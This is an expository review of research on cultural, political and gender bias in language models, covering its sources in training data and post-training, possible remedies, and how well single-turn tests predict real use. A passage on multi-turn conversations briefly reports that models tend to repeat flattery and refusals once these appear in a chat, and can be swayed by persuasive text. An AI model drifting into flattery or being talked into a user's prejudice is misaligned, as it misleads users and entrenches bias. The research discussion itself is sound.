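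The newer *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) covers nine Asian languages. In sentences that called for an Asian item, the four models tested gave the Western one a higher probability in about 30% to 40% of comparisons. That share was only slightly higher in neutral sentences, so the models again made little use of the context. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The developer's region may therefore matter more for knowledge of names and foods than for moral questions, on which Chinese models answer much like American ones.

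### Writing when no culture is named

Open-ended writing gives more direct evidence of a cultural default. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models creative writing prompts with no cultural clues. It compared the models' internal activity during each response with their typical activity for statements about 22 countries. The United States was the closest match for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. If every country were equally likely, each would get about 4.5%. But the method always picks a nearest country, even for a text with no cultural content.

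The default is less consistent in other tasks. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors written for named cultures with default metaphors, written with no culture named. For time and death, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. For success, they were sometimes closer to those of a non-American culture.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found that the same models had conflicting defaults. When asked to guess a user's country without any clue, the models mostly declined, but the country they named most often was the United States. They usually gave measurements in metric units, though, which most Americans don't use in daily life. Once a conversation contained one or two clues, the models almost always identified the country correctly but often still used the wrong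 units. A survey of what models know about a culture would miss this failure to apply that knowledge.

### Which claims survive

The evidence for a general lean holds up best against these objections. The lean appears in models from several companies, in questionnaires with ten questions and with hundreds, and to some extent in free writing. Models could still share a habit of answering that looks like a shared value. On the map's questions about homosexuality and abortion, 10 means "always justifiable", so a model that favours high numbers would look liberal on both. None of Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 prompts reversed the scales. But Haslett and colleagues standardized each model's ratings, which removes a general tendency to rate things high, and all 20 of their models still leaned towards American answers.

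A single model's coordinates are much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the reference point they took from the earlier GPT study. That is more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland in that study, so "closest to Finland" is more precise than the method allows. It is safer to say that GPT-4o is "on the self-expression side", which holds in both studies.

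A ranking of models from most to least Western is hard to defend unless the gaps are large. GPT-4o was 0.8 units from the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B on the map, closer than it was to GPT-4o-mini, but a change of tone can move some models more than 0.8 units. The order could also change with the language, since Han and Liu found that answers grouped by language more than by model. A fair ranking would need to test models in several languages, with several tones and orders of options, and would probably leave many of them tied.

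## Where the biases come from, and what reduces them

Models from rival companies lean towards Western answers and assign women and men to jobs in similar stereotyped patterns, so these biases probably have causes that the companies share. A bias can come from the text a model learns from in pretraining, from the ratings or written principles used to shape it in post-training, or from the way software picks each word of an answer. Addressing one of these sources may not reduce the bias that comes from the others.

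### Whose writing the models learn from

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. It also cites the web survey W3Techs, which found English on 49.6% of websites. W3Techs counts each site once, however many pages it has, while Common Crawl counts the pages it collects. Neither figure measures the share of words in English, which is closer to what a model learns from.

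Some older models learned from text with a much higher share of English than the web has. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites English shares of about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2. The exact mix of languages in the training data of today's leading commercial models is unknown.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column shows the first share divided by the second.

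| Language | Share of web pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Relative to its number of speakers, English has about 13 times as many pages as Arabic.

The language of a text is only a rough guide to who wrote it, since Indians and Nigerians write in English too. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore compared the use of 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour". In one widely used collection of web text, the American form made up 75% of uses where the pair differed in spelling and 67% where it differed in vocabulary. Some of those writers were surely not American, but the figures suggest that the English in training data is more American than the world's English speakers are.

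Many people have written very little of this text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl omits pages that require a login, including much of social media. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,800 training datasets in which African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2% of the content. The analysis also found that relative representation had not significantly improved since 2013.

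Peters and colleagues add that the available text is often written about a group rather than by its members. The phrase "Black women", for instance, may be more common in outsiders' descriptions than in Black women's own accounts. A model told "you are a Black woman" would then repeat what outsiders say. This could explain why, in earlier research, prompts with typical names tended to produce more realistic answers for Black men and women than prompts with group labels did.

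### A model that stops at 1930

The values in Talkie's answers seem to come from its training text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). When The Economist gave Talkie questions from the World Values Survey, its answers rated God as extremely important and expressed strong pride in being a British citizen. According to Why Evolution Is True, its answers also showed stronger support for law and order than those of any of the leading models in the test.

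The comparison has some flaws. Talkie is probably much smaller than the leading models, and its post-training was unusual. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts and first trained it to converse using material from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. The etiquette manuals alone may encourage deference to God and country. Talkie can also give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some later text got through the filters.

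Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin", a model with the same design trained on recent web text, and compared the two models on language, arithmetic and knowledge. Giving both models the values survey before any post-training would be easy, and it would be a much better test of how much of the difference comes from the text alone.

### How state media reaches a chatbot

The best experimental evidence on training text concerns politics. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers favour a government more in its own country's language where the media are less free. This is only a correlation across 37 countries, and patriotic citizens could produce it without state control. To test whether state media could be the cause, the researchers traced the path from training text to the models' answers in China.

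They first searched an open collection of Chinese training text for long passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the collection, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Commercial models had evidently been trained on such text as well, since they completed 3% to 10% of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media when given the first half.

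Next, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets (matched for topic and date), or ordinary web text. All three made the model's answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original version almost 80% of the time.

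For example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, both the original model and the one trained on extra web text answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine human assistants compared the answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but only about half the time on questions that were not about China. The effect was no smaller in stronger models. With a language model as the judge, the figure was 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. The researchers report having since replicated the language comparisons on newer models.

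No one outside the companies can remove state media from a commercial model's training data and compare the results, so its effect on these models remains an inference. The inference is strong because the experiment with Llama shows that the proposed cause produces the effect.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the web text in a large training collection comes from state media, which they define as any state-owned or state-influenced outlet, from Russia's RT to the BBC. These outlets supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 5.3% of the Arabic, but only 0.2% of the Chinese.

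The Chinese figure is far lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. Only 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches came from known government or news sites. That is about 0.2% of the Chinese text, about the same share as Li and colleagues found. A developer who blocked the official sites would therefore miss most of the material.

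Among English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters stopped crawlers from copying their pages. Part of the overall rise occurred because the researchers' source reclassified the American agency behind Voice of America as government-controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on most English answers is probably small.

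### What ratings and principles change

In a common kind of post-training, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer turns these choices into scores and trains the model to favour answers that score well. In the idealized version of this method:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second.

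Suppose a model is equally likely to give a secular or a religious answer to a question about grief, and 60% of raters prefer the secular one, which makes the odds 60 to 40, or 1.5. With β at 0.1, a typical value, training multiplies the ratio of the secular answer's probability to the religious answer's by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. The model would give the secular answer 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but the example shows how a modest majority among raters can lead a model to give the same kind of answer almost every time.

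With written principles, the developer writes rules such as "choose the answer that is less sexist", and a model usually judges which of two answers fits them better. This gives the developer more direct control, but the judging model can also pass on its own habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate how well Talkie followed instructions. After this training, an earlier, smaller Talkie wrote in a numbered-list style that no one had asked for and that doesn't fit writing from 1930.

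It is less clear whose preferences the ratings reflect. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a site where visitors compare chatbots. English accounted for 76% of them, although only about 26% of internet users use it. Just one conversation was in Arabic. Developers who want to rank well on such sites have a reason to please English speakers.

Wilson and colleagues describe Kenya as a leading hub for AI data work, and some of the 134 Kenyan workers they surveyed worked directly for large technology companies. If paid raters' own values strongly shaped the models, one might expect some lean towards Kenyan opinion, but no study has found one. This may be because many of the Kenyan workers do other kinds of labelling, or because raters mostly apply the company's instructions.

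Comparisons of models before and after post-training show that it can change a model's values. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 leaned more liberal than davinci, which was only pretrained. More recent research cited in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) found left-leaning answers in most conversational models but fairly neutral ones in their base versions. The second result needs some caution, because a base model that answered almost at random would also look neutral.

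Post-training seems to shift how a model treats a whole group more easily than it removes associations the model has already learned. In OLMo 3, for example, it raised the share of women, but the ranking of jobs by their share of women still followed stereotypes.

The preference for American English is easier to trace because researchers can count it exactly. Nayeem and Rafiei found it in all six collections of pretraining text they examined. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76% of the matched words were American, rising to 81% in those that record preferences and safety judgements. The models wrote American English by default, and asking for British English helped but didn't consistently override this. No stage corrected the imbalance, perhaps because few developers were looking for it.

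### How sampling turns a tendency into a rule

A low sampling temperature makes a likely answer even likelier. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the model's own probabilities for each possible next token, the software replaces them with:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

Here T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If two options start at 70% and 30%, their squares are 0.49 and 0.09, which add up to 0.58. The first option therefore rises to about 84% (0.49 ÷ 0.58), and the second falls to about 16%. The table shows how the probability of one of two options changes, depending on where it starts.

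| Temperature | 70% becomes | 55% becomes | 11% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 57% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 73% | under 0.01% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Survey studies have used temperatures from 0 to 1, most often 0.7, according to Czolgowski and Iyasele.

Low temperature can therefore make a model portray all workers in a job as members of a group that holds only a small majority. It can also make the model leave a minority out of its stories entirely, as the last column shows, or give the same answer for every survey respondent it simulates.

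Low-temperature sampling can't explain a group difference that is already in the model's probabilities. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option nearly all the probability before any sampling. In the audit of invented workers, GPT-4 at its default temperature gave 99% of the profiles in a typical occupation the same gender. Even if that default had been as low as 0.7, the model's probability for that gender before the temperature adjustment would have been about 96%. Most of the exaggeration must therefore have come from training.

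Temperature also can't reverse the order of two options. If a model is more likely to write "man" than "woman" after "gender:", no setting will make "woman" the more common answer. But temperature can change which group appears more often when several words refer to the same group. Suppose a model starts a story with Jack 40% of the time, Sarah 35% and Emily 25%. At a temperature of 1, 60% of the characters are women, while near zero all of them are men named Jack.

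### Chinese text without Chinese values

The amount of Western text in the training data doesn't fully explain the Western bias, because models that learn from a lot of Chinese text often don't answer more like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues found this on moral questions. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, the Chinese model Yi-6B was within 0.1 units of the GPT models' average position on the cultural map, though such exact positions are unreliable.

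Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three open models from the United States, Poland and China with survey respondents from the same three countries. No model fitted its home country best. The worst match was between China's Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents, with a distance of 0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is like moving each person's answer to a five-point question by about 1.7 points. Qwen was by far the smallest model, so part of the mismatch may reflect limited ability.

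However, Qwen and BLOOM were less WEIRD than GPT-3.5 in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. More varied training text may therefore weaken the Western lean without replacing it with the values of any particular country.

A Chinese model could stay close to American ones because its developers use a lot of English text or train it partly on American models' answers. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related because they learn from the web directly or through one another's output. Another possible reason is that people who write online in China differ from the average Chinese survey respondent, who is probably older and more rural.

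The findings on state media suggest another reason. Waight and colleagues think text influences a model most when there is a lot of it and it phrases key ideas consistently. Chinese state media describe the Communist Party in nearly identical words thousands of times, whereas people who write about divorce disagree with each other. That would explain how the same body of text could change a model's answers about the Party but not about family life. No one has tested this by varying the consistency of the text while keeping the amount the same.

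### Adding data, fine-tuning and changing the rules

Broader training data would address the earliest cause of bias, but progress is slow. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its archive was biased towards English and asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. According to a later update, 67 people had made 266 contributions, adding just over 4,700 web addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month.

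Collecting more text in a language doesn't necessarily capture more of its speakers' views. According to Li and colleagues, government-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, so a developer who simply collected more Uyghur text could produce a model that repeats the Chinese government's account of the Uyghurs. Projects such as Latam-GPT, which aims to train a model exclusively on Latin American data, can choose their sources more carefully. But a regional model can still fit its region poorly, as the poor results of the Arabic model Jais showed.

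Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples, takes much less computing. Czolgowski and Iyasele described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and measured how well each model reproduced each kind's survey answers. They then trained the models on real answers from the five kinds that the models matched worst. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable numbers. The training needed fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

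For the Polish model Bielik, this reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five kinds of people. Most of the mismatch remained, since a reduction of that size would only bring a distance of 0.40 down to 0.33. Bielik's five worst matches were all Americans before the training and all elderly Chinese people afterwards. The new training can affect every answer the model gives, so an adjustment that suits one group may harm another. Developers who fine-tune for one population therefore need to check all the others. They also need to test ordinary advice, because a model could learn to fill in a survey like an elderly American without giving elderly Americans better advice.

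There is much less evidence about changing the written principles. Developers can name a fault directly in a rule and revise the rule without collecting new text. But a model may follow the rule only where the fault is easy to recognize. Training on human feedback had the same weakness with dialect.

Remedies that don't change the training also have limits. Telling the model in the prompt not to stereotype helps only a little, and naming a country in the prompt helps with only some populations. Editing the model's internal representations reduces hiring gaps more than prompting does, but most users can't access those representations.

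A fix can also hide a bias without removing it. Waight and colleagues note that a company could translate every question into English without users seeing it. The model would then give the same political answer in every language, but its training data would still contain state media.

### Should a model be less WEIRD?

Some researchers want models to represent the world's populations more evenly. Zhou and colleagues asked whether this could conflict with human rights. They had five models answer World Values Survey questions about subjects such as stereotypes, trust and immigration. Three models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, from Southeast Asia, the Arab states and Africa.

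The less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that the judges counted as violations, especially on gender and equality. Some models agreed, for example, that a man who can't father children isn't a real man, or that a husband should always know where his wife is.

The result is tentative. The researchers found the judges to be 91% accurate, and a 9% error rate is more than twice the difference between models. All three judges were also among the five models being judged. BLOOM dates from 2022 and is much less capable than GPT-4, so it may have agreed with sexist statements because it handles such questions badly, not because it learned from more cultures. Five models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

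The conflict is real, even if this measurement of it is weak. Those who want models to fit local values can argue that a Jordanian who asks about caring for an ageing parent shouldn't get advice based on Finnish assumptions. But if most people in a country think a husband should control his wife's movements, a wife who asked a model that matched the national average would get advice to obey him, even though she may be one of the many people there who disagree.

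One reply is that human rights are a Western standard. Zhou and colleagues partly met this objection by including the regional charters, which governments outside the West drew up. But those governments don't always share their citizens' opinions, so a charter can conflict with local survey results as easily as the Universal Declaration can. A country can also protect rights strongly without being WEIRD, and Zhou and colleagues mention Costa Rica as an example.

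Much of the conflict disappears if developers separate describing a view from acting on it. A model can report accurately that most people in a country disapprove of divorce without advising a woman there to stay with a violent husband. Developers could also let local custom guide advice on food, worship or hospitality, while applying the same rule against discrimination everywhere. Zhou and colleagues think building human rights principles into a model might only partly resolve the tension. For example, a user facing an arranged marriage may want help to honour the family's wishes or to escape them, and the model can't determine which from a national average or a general principle.

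## What single-turn results say about ordinary use

Someone who asks a chatbot about an arranged marriage will probably send more than one message. They may already have mentioned a sister or a job offer, and the chatbot may have stored their name months earlier. They have a reason for asking and may act on the answer. A single-turn test leaves all of this out, so a bias measured this way could be larger, smaller or different in ordinary use.

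### Do quick tests predict realistic tasks?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether a quick test of gender bias ranks models in the same order as more realistic tasks do. For the quick test, they gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and recorded how likely the next word was to be male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). They used 40 jobs, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women.

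For the realistic tasks, models wrote about people in the same jobs. They wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary product user of the kind designers work with, and a paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers scored each task on neutrality (the average gap between a job's male and female shares, regardless of which is larger), skew (the average lead of the male share) and stereotype (the average lead of the gender people expect in the job).

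The table gives the correlations between the quick test's ranking of seven models and the ranking from each realistic task.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Anyone using the quick test to find the least biased of the seven models would have picked the wrong one in all nine comparisons.

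With only seven models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the nine correlations does, so there could be a moderate link that this sample is too small to detect. The seven models also came from just two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, both now old. These results provide no evidence that quick tests work, but they don't prove that the tests fail.

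Results on one realistic task were no better at predicting results on another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A teacher who wants balanced English exercises therefore can't judge a model by its bedtime stories. All the realistic tasks used one prompt and one answer, so the mismatch comes from the kind of task, not the number of turns.

These correlations concern how the models rank, not the direction of their bias. If every model makes most nurses in its stories women, that pattern can hold across several tasks even if the most stereotyped model differs between them.

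Some newer tests are designed around how models are used. *HALF* (2025) combines 12 datasets meant to resemble real deployments and weights them by the harm that bias could do, so the most serious uses count three times as much as general chat or news summaries. A company with one product would still learn more from the score for that product's use than from the weighted total.

### The same request from Mary and John

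ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. In 2024, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested whether ChatGPT's replies changed with the user's name. It varied who was asking, whereas most of the paired-prompt tests in earlier sections vary the person described in the prompt.

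The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts that paying users had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. Six models answered the prompts with the stored name changed. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies, without being told which had gone to a woman and which to a man, and judged whether the difference fitted a harmful stereotype.

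Replies vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

One request, for example, was for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model chooses each meaning half the time, whatever the name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25%, the reverse. The net rate is zero, as it should be. ChatGPT's actual replies to this request did vary with the name, but asking for "some" projects instead of "5" made the difference disappear.

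In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, pairs of responses that reversed a stereotype were only about a tenth as common as pairs that matched one, so chance explains little of the remaining stereotyping.

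By these figures, about 150,000 of every million chats would have had a stored name, and fewer than 150 of those would have shown a net harmful difference. Any one user would rarely encounter such a difference, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

Rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a user-written profile. The profile comes with a note to the model that the information is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the gap. A researcher who types a name into a prompt reproduces neither setup.

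Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender ones, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name. The racial results are less certain, because the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was 0.86 for gender but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

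The large sample also revealed differences too small to notice in a single chat. GPT-4o judged the story written for a woman more likely to have a female main character in 52.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. An effect that small would be easy to miss with a few hundred prompts, which may be why Van Koevering and Field, with 427 requests, found that adding a name made no difference.

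The study offers good evidence that post-training reduces harmful gender stereotypes. It compared four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred replies. Across 18 tasks and a random sample of chats, these stereotypes were about a fifth as common after this stage as before it.

These low rates are consistent with the much stronger stereotypes in model-written fiction, because the study measured whether the user's name changes the reply, not whether the reply contains a stereotype. If Mary and John both ask for a story about a nurse and both get one about a woman, the net rate is zero. The study also couldn't detect differences that arise because people write in different ways or ask about different things.

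OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the research mainly covers English, two genders and four racial and ethnic groups. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because the prompts are private.

The 2024 rates are out of date, since they describe models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. OpenAI has continued this line of testing, and its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both have a section on first-person fairness.

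### What an earlier conversation changes

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested models with real conversations from two collections of English chats by people who had stated their age, gender and other traits. One collection has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. They wrote 50 questions in each of five areas and tested three open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

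Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distant groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of the 50. Recommended salaries varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

The subject of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the advice. The models recommended higher salaries for people who had discussed luxury travel and lower ones for people who had discussed budgets or looking for a job. Some links make little sense, such as talking about pets making the models more likely to recommend a doctor.

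The next table shows the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to two users, depending on whether they belonged to the same group and had discussed the same topic.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic still got recommendations about $1,500 apart. A change of topic adds $173 to $184 to that gap, and a change of group adds $3 to $14, so a broad label such as "travel" leaves most of the variation unexplained. Topics explained much more of the variation in the larger collection, where the researchers' statistical model accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice. A "topic" there was usually the exact opening prompt, which captures much more of the conversation than a label does.

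The topics people discuss can lead a model to answer groups differently, even if it doesn't guess who the user is. Younger people talked about job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations, so younger people got slightly lower recommendations on average. Similarly, women and non-binary users more often discussed gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and then got more liberal answers to political questions.

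The models probably weren't identifying users very well. When asked to guess seven traits from a conversation, Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, did better than always naming the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Still, adding topics to the statistical model reduced the influence of users' traits by about 14%, so topics account for only part of the group differences, and "proxy" is a rather strong word for them.

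The design is also partly artificial. The users had not asked the final questions themselves, and a person who has just planned a holiday may never ask for legal advice in the same chat. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and allowed only a one-word answer or a number. A model that could explain its answer, or ask about the user's experience, might rely less on an irrelevant holiday.

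### When bias grows, shrinks or changes

Bias seems to shrink when the clues to a person's group are weaker. Models react to explicit labels and to some names, but a conversation about recipes reveals little about who wrote it. In one of the two collections, the gaps between salary advice for men and for women were around $100, compared with $899 for GPT-4o-mini in the résumé test by Keita and colleagues. The models, questions and clues to gender differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

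The bias can also change in kind. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which conversations produced different group differences than stating the user's group did. A test with the label "Black woman" is therefore a poor guide to what a Black woman gets from a chatbot that she has never told about her race. The conversation can also affect advice even when the gap between groups is smaller. With any history at all, the models' answers differed more from their single-turn answers than the groups' answers differed from each other.

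Bias could grow over a conversation if earlier turns influence the model's later answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to repeat refusals and flattery once these have appeared in a chat, and that earlier text can shift a model's political and moral answers, especially text written to persuade it. A user who keeps making jokes about a nationality might get a model to join in, even if it would have declined the first time.

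*FairMT-Bench* (2024) separately tests whether a model recognizes a bias that emerges over several messages, whether it corrects a bias during the exchange, and whether it can follow a user's instructions while remaining fair. A single question could miss a failure on any of these. It could also exaggerate a problem that the user would quickly correct, for example by asking for a woman after getting a story about a male engineer.

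Developers already have methods for testing long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users held extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI checked every reply because some problems appear only after many messages. The same design would suit tests for stereotypes, with simulated users who hint at their background, make a prejudiced remark or object to one.

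### From biased output to people's own words and judgements

A biased answer does little harm if the user ignores it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether suggestions from a Western-leaning model affect what people write. They had 118 people in India and the United States complete writing tasks related to their culture, with and without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, Indian participants' writing was more Western in both subject matter and style.

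The suggestions also saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians, as one would expect from a model with Western defaults. An American writing about Thanksgiving can accept a suggestion about turkey, while an Indian writing about Diwali has to reject it and keep typing, or accept the suggestion anyway. The experiment is better evidence of harm than a survey score because the participants adopted the model's patterns in their own text. It doesn't show whether they would keep writing that way without the suggestions.

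People's judgements can shift, as well as their prose. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. People who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased, and significantly more so than people who interacted with other people.

The researchers give two reasons for the difference. AI systems tend to amplify the biases they learn from people, and people perceive AI systems differently from how they perceive other humans. Together these can form a feedback loop. A manager with a slight preference for male applicants might train a system on past decisions, the system might favour men more strongly, and its recommendations might then strengthen the manager's own preference.

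Biased advice can also sway a decision immediately, as it did in the University of Washington's hiring experiment. That experiment used simulated systems, and Glickman and Sharot studied AI systems in general, with tasks that included perception and emotion. Both studies are therefore stronger evidence of how people respond to biased advice than of how often current chatbots give it.

### Which results carry over

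Single-turn results apply best when ordinary use is also a single turn. Google's answers about being alone with an Algerian are the clearest case, because people typed one query and got one answer. Software that scores thousands of résumés may also send each one in a fresh request, with no conversation to alter the result. Gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added a company's details to the prompt, so the test prompt still has to resemble the real one.

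The stereotypes found in single-turn fiction will probably also appear in stories that parents and teachers request and use without revision. The direction of the bias is more dependable than its size, because the models that rank as most biased differ from one realistic task to another. A low score on BBQ or a sentence-completion test is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another for a classroom.

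Tests that state a person's group are a poor guide to how models respond to users who never mention theirs. For those users, the evidence so far suggests that replies differ little between groups on average but vary widely, and often arbitrarily, between conversations. People who disclose their religion or nationality, or whose chatbot has stored it, may be in a situation closer to the one tested. OpenAI's study covered only names, so it doesn't show how storing such details affects replies.

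The lean towards WEIRD values is the hardest to judge. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggests that it reaches users' writing, but neither OpenAI's researchers nor Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models the cultural map's questions mid-conversation. A Jordanian who has spent weeks discussing family life with a model in Arabic might get advice that fits Jordan better than the model's answer to a single English prompt would suggest. The model might equally recognize the setting and still give the advice it would give a Finn, just as models that identified a user's country often still used the wrong units.
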